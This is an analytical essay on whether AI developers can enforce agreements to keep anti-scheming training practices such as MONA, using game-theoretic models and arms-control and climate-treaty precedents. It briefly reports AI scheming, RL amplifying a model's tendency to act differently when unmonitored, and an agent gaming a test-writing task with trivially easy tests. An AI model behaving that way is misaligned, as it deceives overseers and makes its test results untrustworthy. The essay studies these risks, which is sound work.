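# Threatening to abandon safety practices as a punishment among AI developers

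## What the threat is and what it would have to achieve

Companies that build advanced AI compete with one another, and some precautions that would make their systems safer also make them slower or more expensive to build. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of these companies described each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Developers could agree that each will take such a precaution on condition that its rivals do too. The agreement would need some way to deal with cheating, and the most obvious is for the others to stop taking the precaution as well. It is far from clear that a developer considering cheating should believe this threat, or that the agreement needs it.

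Suppose two developers, Aster and Birch, sell rival AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision. Both have agreed to train their agents by a method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proposed in *MONA* (2025). In ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, a step earns credit for the later rewards it leads to, so an agent can learn a long plan that earns reward in ways its developers do not understand. MONA removes that credit. It reinforces each step only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, and the overseer may not base that judgement on what the step led to. The agent can still pursue long-term goals, but training favours plans that make sense to the overseer.

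In the autumn an outside evaluator with access to both companies reports that Birch trained its newest agent the old way. The agent is better at long jobs, and Aster's customers have started to ask about it. Aster's engineers could switch back within weeks, and the agreement allows this because Aster promised to use the method only as long as Birch did. Should Aster switch back?

The evaluator is the most realistic part of the story. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the AI company he runs, to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, partly so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.

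### Scheming and the price of training against it

The agreement exists to prevent scheming. An AI model schemes when it behaves well in training or testing in order to pursue other goals later, and hides that it is doing so. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word more narrowly, for models that play along with training specifically to gain power later for themselves or other AIs. His main worry is that if doing well in training is a good way to gain power, models with a very wide variety of goals would have reason to do well, so developers could infer little about a model's goals from its performance. He gave a subjective estimate of about 25% that standard methods would produce a schemer if applied to a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model that understands its own situation. He also found reasons for comfort, since scheming takes extra reasoning that may hurt a model's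 performance, and developers may be able to increase this effect deliberately.

Earlier laboratory demonstrations of scheming explicitly told the model how its task conflicted with its goal, so they couldn't show whether scheming would arise without that hint. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) left the hint out and found that reinforcement learning could still amplify a test model's tendency to act differently when unmonitored. This is a problem for an agreement between rivals because a model that schemes well looks fine in testing. Neither Aster nor Birch can measure how much safer the new method made its agent by testing it afterwards.

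An anti-scheming practice is a training choice a developer makes to reduce the chance of scheming, even though it makes development slower or more expensive, or the model less capable. Carlsmith suggests two such practices, which are training on shorter tasks and doing adversarial training before the model understands its own situation. Adversarial training means searching for situations in which the model misbehaves and training the misbehaviour away. He also expects developers to have incentives to train on long tasks instead. MONA counts by extension, because it shortens the period over which training optimises, which is close to what Carlsmith recommends. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for agents that earn high reward through a sequence of steps their designers would not want, which need not involve scheming.

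In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write trivially easy tests, so it scored high on the training reward but low on a better set of tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent scored lower on the training reward but much higher on the held-back tests. A developer that keeps such a safety practice may therefore have to accept worse-looking scores even when it loses nothing of value. Sometimes it does lose something, because the agent will not learn very good strategies that no overseer understands. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought posed limited danger.

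Researchers often call this sort of burden a "safety tax". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measures it by how hard a technique is to implement and how much it reduces general capability, and notes that developers are more likely to adopt techniques with a low tax. Aster and Birch needed a treaty because their practice has more than a negligible safety tax.

### From if-then commitments to conditional ones

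AI developers already make conditional promises. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) asked the major companies to publish "if-then" commitments stating the specific safety measures they would take if they found specific dangerous capabilities in their systems. Under the general form in Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a developer whose model has capability X must delay deployment or further development until protections Y are in place. His worked example is a model that could talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

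The form became common. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Nine of the policies had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. These conditions could realistically be met. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

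A developer making a conditional commitment promises to keep a practice as long as named rivals keep it too. This differs from a basic if-then commitment, where the condition is a fact about the developer's own model. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes such promises for a future in which AI agents themselves develop AI or run AI companies. These agents could commit not to build systems above certain capability thresholds without sufficient guardrails, as long as others do the same.

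Under an if-then commitment, the developer adds safeguards when the condition comes true, but under a conditional commitment it may remove one when a rival breaks the commitment. Removing it would be retaliation in kind, which means answering a breach by no longer meeting the same obligation. A regulator could also fine Birch, or customers could leave, but retaliation in kind is the punishment that Aster can inflict without anyone's help.

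### What "we drop it if you drop it" can do

A clause of this sort can deter a breach, protect the developer that invokes it, or assure a rival willing to keep safety practices that it will not be the only one doing so. The same clause may do one of these well and another badly.

Deterrence happens before any breach. Birch considers dropping the practice, foresees that Aster would follow, concludes that its advantage would be short-lived, and keeps the practice. If deterrence works, Aster never has to carry out its threat.

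Protection matters only after a rival has broken a promise, or if it never made one. Aster has then fallen behind and wants to catch up. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments can contain an "escape clause" that lets a developer stop complying if someone outside the commitments comes close to building more capable models. Clauses like this need not punish anybody. The rival may never have promised anything, and the clause works even if the rival never notices the developer using it.

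Assurance suits a rival that wants to keep the safety practice and fears only being the one developer that does. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but one who tries alone goes hungry, and each would gladly join in if sure of the other. OpenAI took largely this view when presenting a paper on cooperation between developers. It said that developers cooperate by taking precautions while they continue to compete, and that they are more likely to take them when confident that competitors will too. Researchers quoted in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* think firms may sometimes even support regulation, because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace.

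If assurance is all that Aster and Birch need, the threatening half of the sentence hardly matters. Each needs to believe the other's "we keep it if you keep it", which can be achieved in different ways. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models act in strategic situations, includes some prompts in which the other party only sends a message about what it intends to do, and others in which it has signed a contract with independent monitoring and substantial financial penalties. The message may be enough for a willing rival, perhaps with some monitoring so that it can go on believing the message, but a rival that is tempted to cheat needs the penalties.

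The purposes can also conflict. A release clause that Aster can invoke on mere suspicion protects Aster well but gives Birch little assurance, because a misunderstanding could leave Birch following the practice alone.

### When a threat deters

To deter Birch, the punishment has to hurt Birch, and Birch has to expect that Aster would carry it out.

The threat can deter Birch only if Birch expects to be worse off after Aster returns to the old method than if both had kept the practice. Aster's return would take away Birch's lead and expose everyone, including Birch, to a second developer's riskier agents. But if Birch thinks scheming is unlikely, it will count only the lost lead as a harm, and it may have won enough customers before the evaluator's report to make cheating worthwhile anyway.

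The threat must also be credible, meaning that the punisher would still want to carry it out after the breach. This is hard because by then the threat has failed to prevent the breach, and Aster has to decide whether dropping the practice is a good idea in the circumstances it now faces. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022) reports that in a modelled short race for AI supremacy, voluntary commitments backed by sanctions led to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario. This is somewhat encouraging for sanctions in general, but it doesn't settle whether a developer would impose this particular one, which partly harms the developer itself.

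Aster could try to bind itself in advance, so that it has to retaliate whether it wants to or not. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats credible commitments as a remedy when parties cannot trust one another, but warns that they can also leave people without recourse when the stakes are high, or be used for extortion and brinkmanship. If Aster did bind itself, it would have to make its own agents more dangerous just when a rival's agents had become more dangerous too.

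Retaliation works differently here than in arms treaties, which is where most people's intuitions about it come from. A state that answers a breach by building its own missiles recovers the position it gave up by signing. If a developer responds to a breach by dropping an anti-scheming practice, it regains speed but has more reason to distrust the model it builds.

### Empty, or hardly needed

The threat may be empty. After the breach, Aster can stay careful and be somewhat behind, or keep level with Birch by running an agent that may be scheming inside Aster, with access to Aster's code. A careful developer may well prefer to be behind. Birch can predict this, so the threat does not deter it. Worse, the developers most eager to sign such an agreement will tend to be those that take scheming most seriously, and they are the least likely to retaliate by training their own models less safely.

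The same facts also suggest that the threat is hardly needed. If fear of its own models would make Aster keep the practice even after a breach, the same fear should have given Birch a reason to keep it too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether developers lose control of a model depends on, among other things, how carefully they train it. He also describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread without enforcement. Recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in it. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and he grants that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. In his earlier essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but he made common safety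 standards a separate step that requires coordination across the industry.

Both conclusions depend on the assumption that the practice protects the developer that uses it, and neither explains why Birch dropped it. Birch may think scheming is unlikely, or it may take the danger as seriously as Aster does but think being first is worth the risk. Aster could then infer little from its own caution about what Birch will do.

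The two conclusions may also hold under different conditions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance. Safety research moves at a fixed pace, and once the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, each firm does better by racing forever than under joint restraint, whatever its rival does, so no threat can hold it back. When the risk is intermediate, racing is the best response to a rival that always races, so the threat to race forever after any breach is credible. That threat can sustain restraint if the firms discover breaches soon enough. When the risk is high, a firm in the lead gains by keeping to the safe pace for a while even against a rival that never slows down, so the threat to race forever is not credible. Restraint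 can still last in this case, however long a breach stays hidden.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms face the same hazard, which depends only on how far the leading firm has gone. A firm that has fallen behind can therefore speed up without adding to the danger until it takes the lead. Aster and Birch are in a different position, because a training practice changes the models of the developer that uses it. If Aster also drops the practice, its own agents will have a higher chance of scheming, as Birch's already do.

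## A two-developer model with numbers

Whether Aster should accept that extra risk depends on how it compares with the business Aster would win back. A small illustrative model with invented numbers makes the comparison exact. It is simpler than the published models of AI races and is meant only to separate the safety gain that stays with the developer from the part that goes to its rival.

In each round, which might be one generation of models, Aster and Birch each keep or drop the practice. A developer that keeps it gives up *c* in money, time and capability, and gets an own-risk benefit *s*, the value it puts on its own models being safer. The rival gets a spillover benefit *e*, since Birch is also safer if Aster's agents are not scheming. If only one developer keeps the practice, it suffers a competitive loss *L*, and the other gains the same amount. The table shows Aster's payoffs, and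 Birch's are symmetric.

| | Birch keeps | Birch drops |
|---|---|---|
| Aster keeps | s + e − c | s − c − L |
| Aster drops | e + L | 0 |

If Birch keeps the practice, Aster moves from s + e − c to e + L by dropping it. The gain, c + L − s, is Aster's temptation to defect. If Birch has already dropped the practice, Aster moves from s − c − L to 0 by following, so its gain from retaliating is also c + L − s.

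The gains are equal because dropping the practice has the same effects for Aster whether Birch keeps it or drops it. Aster saves the cost, gives up its own-risk benefit, and improves its competitive position by L, moving from level to ahead if Birch keeps the practice and from behind to level if Birch drops it. The spillover benefit doesn't affect the gain, because the amount Aster receives depends only on what Birch does.

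If Birch is just like Aster, the threat is therefore credible exactly when it is needed to prevent cheating. When c + L − s is positive, each developer would cheat if nothing deterred it, and would also want to respond to cheating by dropping the practice. When c + L − s is negative, neither developer would do either of these things, so the threat is not credible but also not needed.

This example fixes c = 4, L = 3 and e = 5, and varies only how much a developer values the safety of its own models.

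| s | Both keep | Keeps alone | Drops alone | Both drop | Gain from dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | −5 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | −1 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0 | −1 |

At s = 2, a developer loses by keeping the practice even without competition, since it costs 4 and returns 2. The developers want an agreement only because each values the other's restraint at 5. At s = 6, a developer with no rival would keep the practice, so competition is the only reason to drop it. If its rival cheats, a developer at s = 6 gains 1 by following, whether it wants to punish the rival or just win back its customers, so a threat and a release clause can lead to the same act. At s = 8, each developer keeps the practice whatever the other does.

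### Adding later rounds

In a single round at s = 2 or s = 6, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Both drop the practice and get 0, although both would prefer that both kept it. Companies can sometimes escape this dilemma with a contract that a court will enforce. According to a paper on environmental treaties from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, states have no such court and need agreements that enforce themselves. Aster and Birch are in the same position if no court or regulator will enforce their agreement, so they have to rely on what each will do in later rounds.

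The simplest arrangement is permanent retaliation. Each developer keeps the practice until one drops it, and then both drop it forever. At s = 2, Birch gets 3 in every round if it is honest, but 8 once and 0 afterwards if it cheats. Honesty is worthwhile if Birch gives the next round's payoff at least 0.625 of the weight it gives this round's. At s = 6, a weight of 0.125 is enough, so even a very impatient developer would keep the practice.

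In general, the smallest sufficient weight is (c + L − s) / (e + L). The numerator is what Birch gains by cheating for a round. The denominator is what Birch then loses in each later round because Aster retaliates, namely the spillover benefit and the lead. The FAO paper gives a condition of the same form for countries that share a resource.

A higher own-risk benefit therefore makes the threat easier to rely on, until the benefit is so high that the threat is no longer credible. At s = 6.9, Aster would gain only 0.1 by retaliating, but Birch would also gain only 0.1 by cheating, so even a tiny weight on the future would deter Birch.

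The weight also depends on how quickly breaches are discovered. Suppose the payoffs accrue every three months and each quarter counts for nine tenths of the one before. At s = 2, the agreement holds if Aster discovers a breach within four quarters, but not if it needs five. At s = 6, the agreement holds even if discovery takes nineteen quarters. Fudenberg and Koh, whose intermediate case also depends on prompt discovery, suggest that outside evaluators embedded in the companies could shorten the delay, as the evaluator who caught Birch is meant to do.

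Game theorists call a set of strategies subgame-perfect if, after anything that might have happened, including a breach, no player could do better by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. If Birch has cheated and Aster expects it never to return to the practice, then at s = 2 Aster gets 0 by retaliating and −5 by not retaliating, so permanent retaliation passes this test. At s = 8, Aster gets 0 by retaliating and 1 by not retaliating, so the threat fails.

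### Calling the punishment off

Subgame perfection rules out gains from one player changing its strategy alone, but Aster and Birch can also talk and agree to change together. Suppose that s = 6, Birch has cheated, and both have begun the permanent retaliation that earns each of them 0. Birch proposes that they stop retaliating and go back to earning 7 each. Aster would gain by agreeing, and if Birch expected this before it cheated, the threat did not deter it.

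Farrell and Maskin made this objection to punishments that hurt both the innocent and the guilty party in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), and proposed a stricter test. An agreement is weakly renegotiation-proof if it is subgame-perfect and none of the situations it can lead to is worse for both players than another. Permanent retaliation fails this test because both players would rather go back to the start.

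Cooperation can survive the stricter test if the cheat does penance by cooperating for a while as its victim defects. In the prisoner's dilemma that Farrell and Maskin use as an example, the victim earns 3 during the penance and only 2 under mutual cooperation, so it would lose by forgiving early. For Aster and Birch, penance would mean that Birch returns to the practice while Aster trains the old way for a round. Aster would earn 8 in that round, more than the 3 or 7 it would get by letting Birch off.

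Birch receives −5 during its penance at s = 2, and it could refuse by dropping the practice again. Refusing would leave it 5 better off now, but it would then have to do the penance in the next round, which would leave it 8 worse off than a normal round. Birch therefore accepts if it gives the next round a weight of at least 5/8, or 0.625. The threshold for permanent retaliation is the same, so one round of penance deters as well as endless punishment.

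More generally, Farrell and Maskin show that sufficiently patient players can sustain an outcome if, for each player, there is a punishment that leaves that player worse off for cheating than under the agreement, however it responds, and the other player at least as well off. For identical developers with s below 7, penance meets both requirements. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found and repaired a faulty step in Farrell and Maskin's proof.

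This kind of penalty has a poor record in practice, because the offender has to impose it on itself. The economist Scott Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) describes how the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, dealt with countries that exceeded their emissions limits. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it also had to agree to its limit for that period, so it could hold out for a generous one, or it could miss the target again and carry the penalty forward. Birch could likewise promise to make up for its violation on its next model and then ask for easier terms.

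### Disagreement about the danger

Everything so far depends on the developers being alike. Let Aster have s = 8 and Birch s = 2. They may have the same technology and customers, and differ only in how likely they think scheming is.

Birch now gains 5 by dropping the practice, so Aster needs a way to deter it. But once Birch has dropped the practice, Aster gets 1 by staying careful and 0 by retaliating, so it stays careful. Birch can predict this, so it drops the practice and gets 8 in every round instead of 3. Aster gets 1 instead of 9 and has no threat that it would want to carry out.

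Aster might retaliate briefly to get Birch back, accepting a few rounds at 0 for the sake of many at 9. Some strategies make this threat subgame-perfect, provided that Birch is patient enough and that Aster expects Birch to abandon the practice for good if it goes unpunished. But these strategies fail if the two developers can renegotiate. Once Birch has returned to the practice and is doing its penance, Aster gets 8 by training the old way and 9 by resuming the practice at once. Birch also wants the penance to end, so both would agree to end it early. Aster's best possible payoff is 9, and it gets this only when both developers keep the practice, so no punishment of Birch can leave Aster as well off as the agreement does. By Farrell and Maskin's conditions, full cooperation between these two is therefore not renegotiation-proof, however patient they are.

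Setting e at 5 for both developers probably makes the threat look more effective than it would be. If Birch thinks scheming is unlikely, it will worry less about scheming in Aster's agents as well as in its own. Suppose Birch puts the spillover benefit, e, at 2.5. Even if Aster were certain to retaliate forever, Birch would have to give the next round a weight of at least 0.91 to be deterred. If Birch puts e below 2, it would rather both developers dropped the practice, so it has no reason to sign.

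Aster may try to hide how worried it is. If Birch, still with e at 5, sees a 70% chance that Aster would retaliate, the weight Birch needs rises from 0.625 to 0.89, and it keeps rising as Birch's doubts grow. Yet a developer that takes scheming seriously would usually like to say so. Doing so might persuade Birch that scheming is likely, which would raise Birch's own s, and the agreement may then need no enforcement. But if Birch is persuaded only that Aster believes this, Aster has revealed that its threat is a bluff.

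Paying Birch would work better. Birch's restraint is worth 8 per round to Aster, the difference between 9 and 1, while dropping the practice is worth only 5 to Birch. If Aster paid Birch 6 per round to keep the practice, Aster would get 3 instead of 1, and Birch would get 9 instead of 8. Aster could also credibly threaten to stop paying if Birch dropped the practice, since stopping would save Aster money and leave its own models as safe as before.

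### When either developer's failure harms both

The model has treated Aster's own-risk benefit as fixed. But a scheming AI that escaped its developer's control could harm everyone, and in that case Aster's benefit from its own caution depends on what Birch does.

Suppose Aster and Birch each have a 5% chance of a disastrous failure if they keep the practice and a 15% chance if they drop it. The failures are independent, and either one ruins both companies. If both keep the practice, the risk of disaster is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. If only Aster drops it, the risk rises by 9.5 percentage points to 19.25%. If Birch has already dropped it, Aster's doing the same raises the risk by 8.5 points, from 19.25% to 27.75%. If Birch's own risk were 60%, Aster would add only 4 points, from 62% to 66%. Aster adds less risk when Birch is more reckless because some of the disasters Aster might cause would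 have happened anyway.

This can make retaliation credible where it was not, but the effect is small for modest risks. Suppose Aster's caution removes 9.5 points of risk when Birch is careful, Aster values that reduction at 8, and the value is proportional to the points removed. When Birch is careless, Aster's caution removes 8.5 points, worth about 7.2. Caution costs Aster 7 in expense and lost business, so Aster remains careful. If Birch's risk were 60%, the value would fall to about 3.4, well below 7, and Aster would want to retaliate. But the threat would also deter Birch much less, because Aster's retaliation would add only 4 points to the danger Birch already faces from its own models.

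The correction does change the outcome in a narrow band. A developer that values its own caution at 7.5 when its rival is careful values it at 6.7 when its rival is careless, so it keeps the practice if its rival does and drops it otherwise. Two such developers are in a stag hunt, and they need assurance that the other will keep the practice more than they need punishment.

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies this kind of problem, with airline security as its first example. For a wide range of costs and risks, identical parties have two stable outcomes, one in which all of them pay for protection and one in which none does. A party can also have less reason to protect itself as more of the others go unprotected, and in some cases almost none. With the failure rates above, a developer with ten careless rivals would add only 2 points to the total risk by becoming careless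 itself. For parties that differ, *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions under which a change by some of them leads the rest to change too.

### Punishing by polluting

Environmental treaties have had the same difficulty for decades. If one country breaks an agreement to cut emissions, the others can respond by polluting more, but the extra pollution harms them too. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, analysed such treaties with two models, one of which is a repeated game where the agreement must be renegotiation-proof. In both models, treaties can achieve little when many countries share the resource.

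Barrett's later paper, *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), reaches the result with very little mathematics. In one of its examples, a country that cuts its pollution loses 4, and every country, itself included, gains 3. With two countries, full cooperation gives each of them 2. If one cheats and then does penance by cutting alone, the other gets 3, so it is willing to let the penance continue. With three countries, full cooperation gives each of them 5. While one does penance, the other two get only 3 each, so they would rather forgive it immediately, and the threat that sustains cooperation between two countries fails.

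Large agreements can hold, but mainly where they achieve little. If cutting pollution costs a country 149 and brings every country, including itself, 1, Barrett's condition allows 150 countries to cooperate fully, but each is then only 1 better off than if none had cut. Countries that suspend an agreement to punish one member's breach lose its benefits themselves, so they are less willing to do it when the agreement is more valuable to them.

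Two players can always sustain cooperation in Barrett's model, so an example with only Aster and Birch is the favourable case. METR counted twelve companies with safety policies. To punish one of them, the other eleven would have to make their own models more dangerous, which would endanger one another as well as the offender.

Conditional offers have not done well in climate diplomacy either. According to Barrett's 2008 article, the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax in 1992 on the condition that other rich countries did the same. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax. At Kyoto the Europeans offered to cut emissions by 15% if the others would, and eventually agreed to 8%. These episodes show that conditional offers can be refused, but not that they never work, since the other countries may have had little to gain from accepting.

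The treaty that protects the ozone layer has done much better, and it resembles the case of Aster at s = 8 and Birch at s = 2. According to Barrett's 1998 paper, the benefits of banning ozone-destroying chemicals were so large that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one. The hard part was bringing in poorer countries and keeping production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Nobody proposed punishing these countries by releasing more of the chemicals. Rich countries paid for poorer ones to comply, and the treaty banned trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, though by 2008 its members had never had to impose that ban.

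### What the model leaves out

The equality between the temptation to cheat and the gain from retaliating assumes that a lead helps the developer that gains it as much as it hurts the one that falls behind, which may not be true in real markets. With c still at 4 and s at 6, if being ahead is worth only 1 and being behind means a loss of 3, neither developer wants to cheat first, but each would follow a rival that did. If being ahead is instead worth 3 and being behind means a loss of 1, each is tempted to cheat, but neither would retaliate. In that case, the threat is needed to deter cheating but isn't credible, even between identical developers.

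A lead may also persist after the punishment begins. In this model, Birch's advantage disappears as soon as Aster drops the practice too, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that races undetected builds up a lead that its rival cannot close just by racing too. If Birch at s = 2 kept an advantage worth 2 in every later round, permanent retaliation would deter it only at a weight of 0.83 or more. If the advantage were worth 3, Birch would be as well off during the punishment as under the agreement, so the threat could not deter it.

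The model also assumes that each developer knows what the other values, except that Birch is unsure whether Aster would retaliate. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) relaxes this assumption for two firms that must each decide when to stop developing for good. Each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible, and faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting until it has seen the other stop. The paper opens with remarks from January 2026 by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and by Amodei. Both said that they would favour slowing down if their competitors did the same, as players in a stag hunt would, but a developer tempted to cheat would also have reason to say this.

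Finally, the model includes only the two companies' payoffs, and each round starts as if the previous one had done no lasting harm. With the failure rates used above, two developers that both keep the practice have a 36% chance of getting through ten rounds without a disaster. If only Aster keeps it, the chance is 12%. If Aster retaliates permanently, it is 4%. Much of the harm from the additional disasters would fall on people outside the agreement, whose losses are not in the table.

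## Arms control, where retaliation restores the retaliator's position

States have made agreements like Aster and Birch's for decades, each promising to do without a weapon as long as the other does. A country usually disarms to get the other side to disarm. In the two-developer model, this means the country's own-risk benefit from disarming is close to zero, so its threat to rearm is normally credible.

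### Why a breach needs an answer

By 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union had apparently gone well over a year without testing nuclear weapons, despite having no signed agreement. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published that year, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) thought this was partly because each would probably resume testing if the other did. He called this expectation the main sanction of any arms-control agreement. A signed treaty would be just as conditional as the informal pause. He and Morton Halperin developed the approach in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), whose premise is that enemies can have a common interest in restraint. If Schelling is right, a state that does not respond to a breach removes the other side's main reason to comply.

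Fred Iklé, who later ran the US arms control agency, asked in a 1961 article what would happen after a violation came to light. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé argued that good inspections will not deter a government that expects to discourage, evade or absorb the response. The injured country may have long-term policies it does not want to endanger over one violation, and people around the world soon forget violations. Iklé thought economic and political sanctions would achieve little without military ones.

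Iklé divided the military responses into those that restore the situation before the agreement and those that go further. He expected restorative measures to deter poorly, because a violator that escapes detection wins and one that is caught is no worse off than without a treaty ("heads you lose, tails we're even"). Permanent retaliation in the two-developer model is also purely restorative, but it can still deter a violator that valued the agreement. Iklé's objection applies in full to a violator that cares little about the agreement. His remedy was enough new military spending that the violator might end up weaker than before. The injured country would then have to accept a heavier defence burden and the risk of a fiercer arms race, so even among states the most effective threat also hurts the country that carries it out.

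Experience supports his pessimism. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines German rearmament after the First World War, a forbidden Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, Iraq's evasion of UN disarmament demands, and North Korea's nuclear programme. Only the radar case ended peacefully in compliance, after the United States had insisted for six years that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar. In the other three, the violator generally cared more about violating than the other side cared about stopping it. Because all four cases involved cheating, they cannot be used to estimate how often the fear of a response prevents it.

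A response can also come too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies this point to a pause in AI development agreed between a leading country and a follower. If the follower secretly resumes work, the gap between them shrinks while the leader, still paused, discovers the breach and prepares its response. The leader has to finish responding before the follower can catch up. As catch-up times fall, a response that was once fast enough becomes too slow.

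### The INF Treaty: a threat carried out

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. Similar missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal, and the treaty did not bind other countries.

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the US State Department first reported in July 2014 that Russia had broken the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile. In March 2017 a senior US official confirmed that Russia had begun deploying the missile. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of also violating the treaty.

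For several years the United States responded without leaving the treaty. Koch and colleagues report that the Obama administration considered economic and military measures but took none publicly. The Trump administration decided to develop a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, partly because of the Russian breach. It also began research on ground-launched missiles, and the treaty allowed this research as long as nobody tested or built the missiles. These steps put some pressure on Russia without releasing it from its obligations.

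On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its participation the same day, and the treaty lapsed in August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) defended the withdrawal, arguing that compliance by one side alone was "not sustainable".

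The United States soon retaliated in kind. It carried out its first test of a formerly banned missile on 18 August, sixteen days after the treaty lapsed, according to Janes. Deployment took much longer. In 2024, ten years after the first public accusation, the US Army took Typhon, a ground launcher for missiles of the forbidden ranges, to the Philippines for exercises. It took the launcher to Japan in 2025. *US Army fires Tomahawk missile from new Typhon launcher during Philippines drill* (Chavez, 2026) reports that the army fired a Tomahawk cruise missile from a Typhon during a drill in the Philippines in May 2026.

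The United States thus regained the freedom to build these weapons, but it has used that freedom mainly against a country that never signed the treaty. Woody (2026), in *US Army long-range fires make a splash on the frontline with China*, describes the Army's missile upgrades as largely a response to China's arsenal. Leaving the treaty freed the United States from a restriction more than it punished Russia. In Europe, where the Russian missile was the problem, land-based missile forces are still unequal. The United States promised Germany a missile unit in 2024 and then cancelled the deployment. Liang (2026), in *Intermediate-Range Missile Deployment in Doubt*, traces the reversal to the German chancellor's criticism of the US war against Iran. A dispute unrelated to the treaty stopped the response, much as Iklé would have expected.

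In exchange, the United States gave up its legal right to hold Russia to the treaty's limits. On the day of the withdrawal, Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, objected, correctly, that it would not eliminate Russia's missiles. Russia proposed that both sides refrain from deploying such missiles, but the United States and its allies rejected the offer almost immediately. In 2025, after the Typhon deployments, Russia ended its unilateral moratorium (Liang 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*).

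The United States carried out its threat to end the treaty, so the threat was credible, but it neither prevented Russia's breach nor reversed it. Threatening to end an agreement has little effect on a party that would not mind losing it, and Russia may have had little to lose. President Putin had complained since 2007 that the treaty restricted only two countries while Russia's neighbours acquired the missiles it banned.

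### New START: withholding information

The response to Russia's next breach was much narrower. New START, in force from 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. It also let each side check on the other through inspections, regular data exchanges, and notifications when missiles and bombers moved or changed status.

The two governments paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. NTI's *Risky Business* explains that Russia was expected to keep observing the weapons limits and giving notice of missile launches, but to end inspections, data exchanges and most other notifications.

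The United States considered the suspension legally invalid and responded in June 2023 with what the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) calls "lawful countermeasures". According to the Arms Control Association, the United States stopped its daily notifications, barred Russian inspectors from its territory, and withheld telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits in flight. It still published the total size of its forces, without the details, and kept its arsenal within the treaty's limits.

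The United States retaliated carefully and in kind. It withheld roughly what Russia was withholding, could easily start providing it again, and gave up very little military strength. But it also regained little, because withholding its own information gave it no view of Russian forces. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control specialists, expected both sides to lose confidence over time that the other was observing the warhead limit. That loss of confidence matters because, as Schelling explained in 1960, a state that overestimates its rival's forces may start a crash programme, and the rival then has to spend money to keep up. A country can therefore benefit from its enemy knowing the truth about its forces. Russia did not return to full compliance before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

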